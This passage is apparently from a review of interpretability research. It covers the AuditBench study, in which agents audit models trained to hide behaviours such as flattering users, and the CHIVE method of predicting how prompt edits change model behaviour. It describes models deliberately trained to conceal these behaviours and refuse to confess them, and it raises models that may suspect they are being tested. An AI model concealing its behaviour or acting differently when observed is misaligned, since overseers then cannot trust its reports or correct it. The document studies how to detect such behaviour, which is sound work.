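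Agents can repeat an audit far more often than people can. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to admit these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. Whatever the tools, it could also chat with the model. An audit succeeded if at least one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

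| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
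| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model, and without the helper they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change activations helped with some models, particularly those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They helped less with models that had learned from example conversations or had been trained more effectively not to confess.

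Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agents sometimes neglected a tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or did not guess correctly from the evidence. Kaur and colleagues saw something similar in people, who could look at a suspicious chart without drawing the right conclusion. Explanation methods therefore need to be tested with the people or agents who will use them.

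### Predicting the effect of a change

Hidden behaviours trained into a model may be easier to detect than natural faults, because the training tends to leave unusual content in the activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested explanations on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained in. The true causes of such behaviour are usually unknown, so they tested whether an explanation helps to predict how changing the prompt affects the model's behaviour.

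In one example, a function called `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs were renamed `a` and `b`, it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names were evidently the cause.

The researchers built a system called CHIVE to collect such cases:

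1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collects new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

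The test uses the measured results because the agent's explanation could be wrong. Each item is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the rate moved by 50 points or more and false if it moved by 15 or less. The test leaves out anything in between, so chance variation in 30 responses is unlikely to decide the answer. Renaming the inputs moved the rate by 83 points. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from edits the agent had thought worth testing.

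For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained after the researchers had removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur in a second test. Another AI agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could do this with the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
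- **Natural-language autoencoders** produce written descriptions of activations, as in the Russian case.
- **Sparse autoencoders** list the most active features at chosen words, with a short label for each.

The table shows the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
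|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for other limits on tool use. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better instructions and settings, but it found none.

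The agents did pay attention to the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more inclined to say that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, a model had filled in the streaming channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's settings. The agent thought this likely when it saw only the conversation, but the descriptions of the activations mentioned famous streamers, which persuaded it that the setting did not matter.

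The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The agent had to infer the causal link, and the conversation was already a good basis for doing so.

Supporters of these tools could reply that the tools are meant to suggest causes, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this argument on four published cases, including the answers in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause the tool had helped find was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the right answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced the wording. Even so, the result suggests that finding a possible cause is often easier than deciding which one is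 right.

The test excludes tools that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment. It is also limited to behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt. In those cases, a developer could run the experiment and would not need a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended this kind of direct test after proving their theorems about attribution. Explanations matter more when no such test exists, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected that someone was testing it.

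All the predictors were AI agents, so the results apply to people only indirectly. A person might predict less accurately from the conversation alone and benefit more from a tool. But people would have less patience for dozens of descriptions, and some of the descriptions were misleading enough to fool a strong model.

### Asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models predicted these changes well, even for types of prompt that were not in the training data, and did about as well as Opus 4.8. But they did not seem to have any special knowledge of themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as accurately as Qwen did. Findings from other studies conflict on whether models have such knowledge.

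When models were trained to explain their behaviour freely, their explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that often did not occur. Developers can still ask a model for its reasons, as long as they treat the answer as a suggestion to test.

### What remains for people

In CHIVE, AI models do most of what a human debugger used to do. They identify the behaviour, propose causes and run the experiments, at a cost of about two dollars per case. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a system that compares versions of a model saved during training and describes in ordinary language what the training rewarded. In one case, it found that a reward intended to make a model safer also made it more permissive about illegal acts.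 Other models check whether each description is clear, and people then rate some of the results.

People still decide what counts as a fault. An agent can establish that changing a word alters an answer, but a person has to judge whether the answer should depend on that word. Karvonen and colleagues spent more effort on the screening step than on any other, because the model kept flagging uninteresting behaviour. They had to review its choices repeatedly and supply 185 examples of what they were looking for.

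Anthropic already uses some of these methods in its regular work. Its researchers used natural-language autoencoders in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also include findings from interpretability tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, those findings often concern questions with no known answer, such as whether a model secretly suspects it is being tested, and most come with warnings about how far to trust them.

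There is less evidence that people who write prompts use explanations regularly. In 2024, Tenney and colleagues wrote that most practitioners saw only a model's input and output text. Sequence Salience and CafGa are both freely available, but that is little evidence of how many people use them. Participants who tried CafGa found it helpful for understanding a model, but when asked whether they would like to use it frequently, those with machine-learning experience averaged 4.0 out of 7 and the others 3.3.
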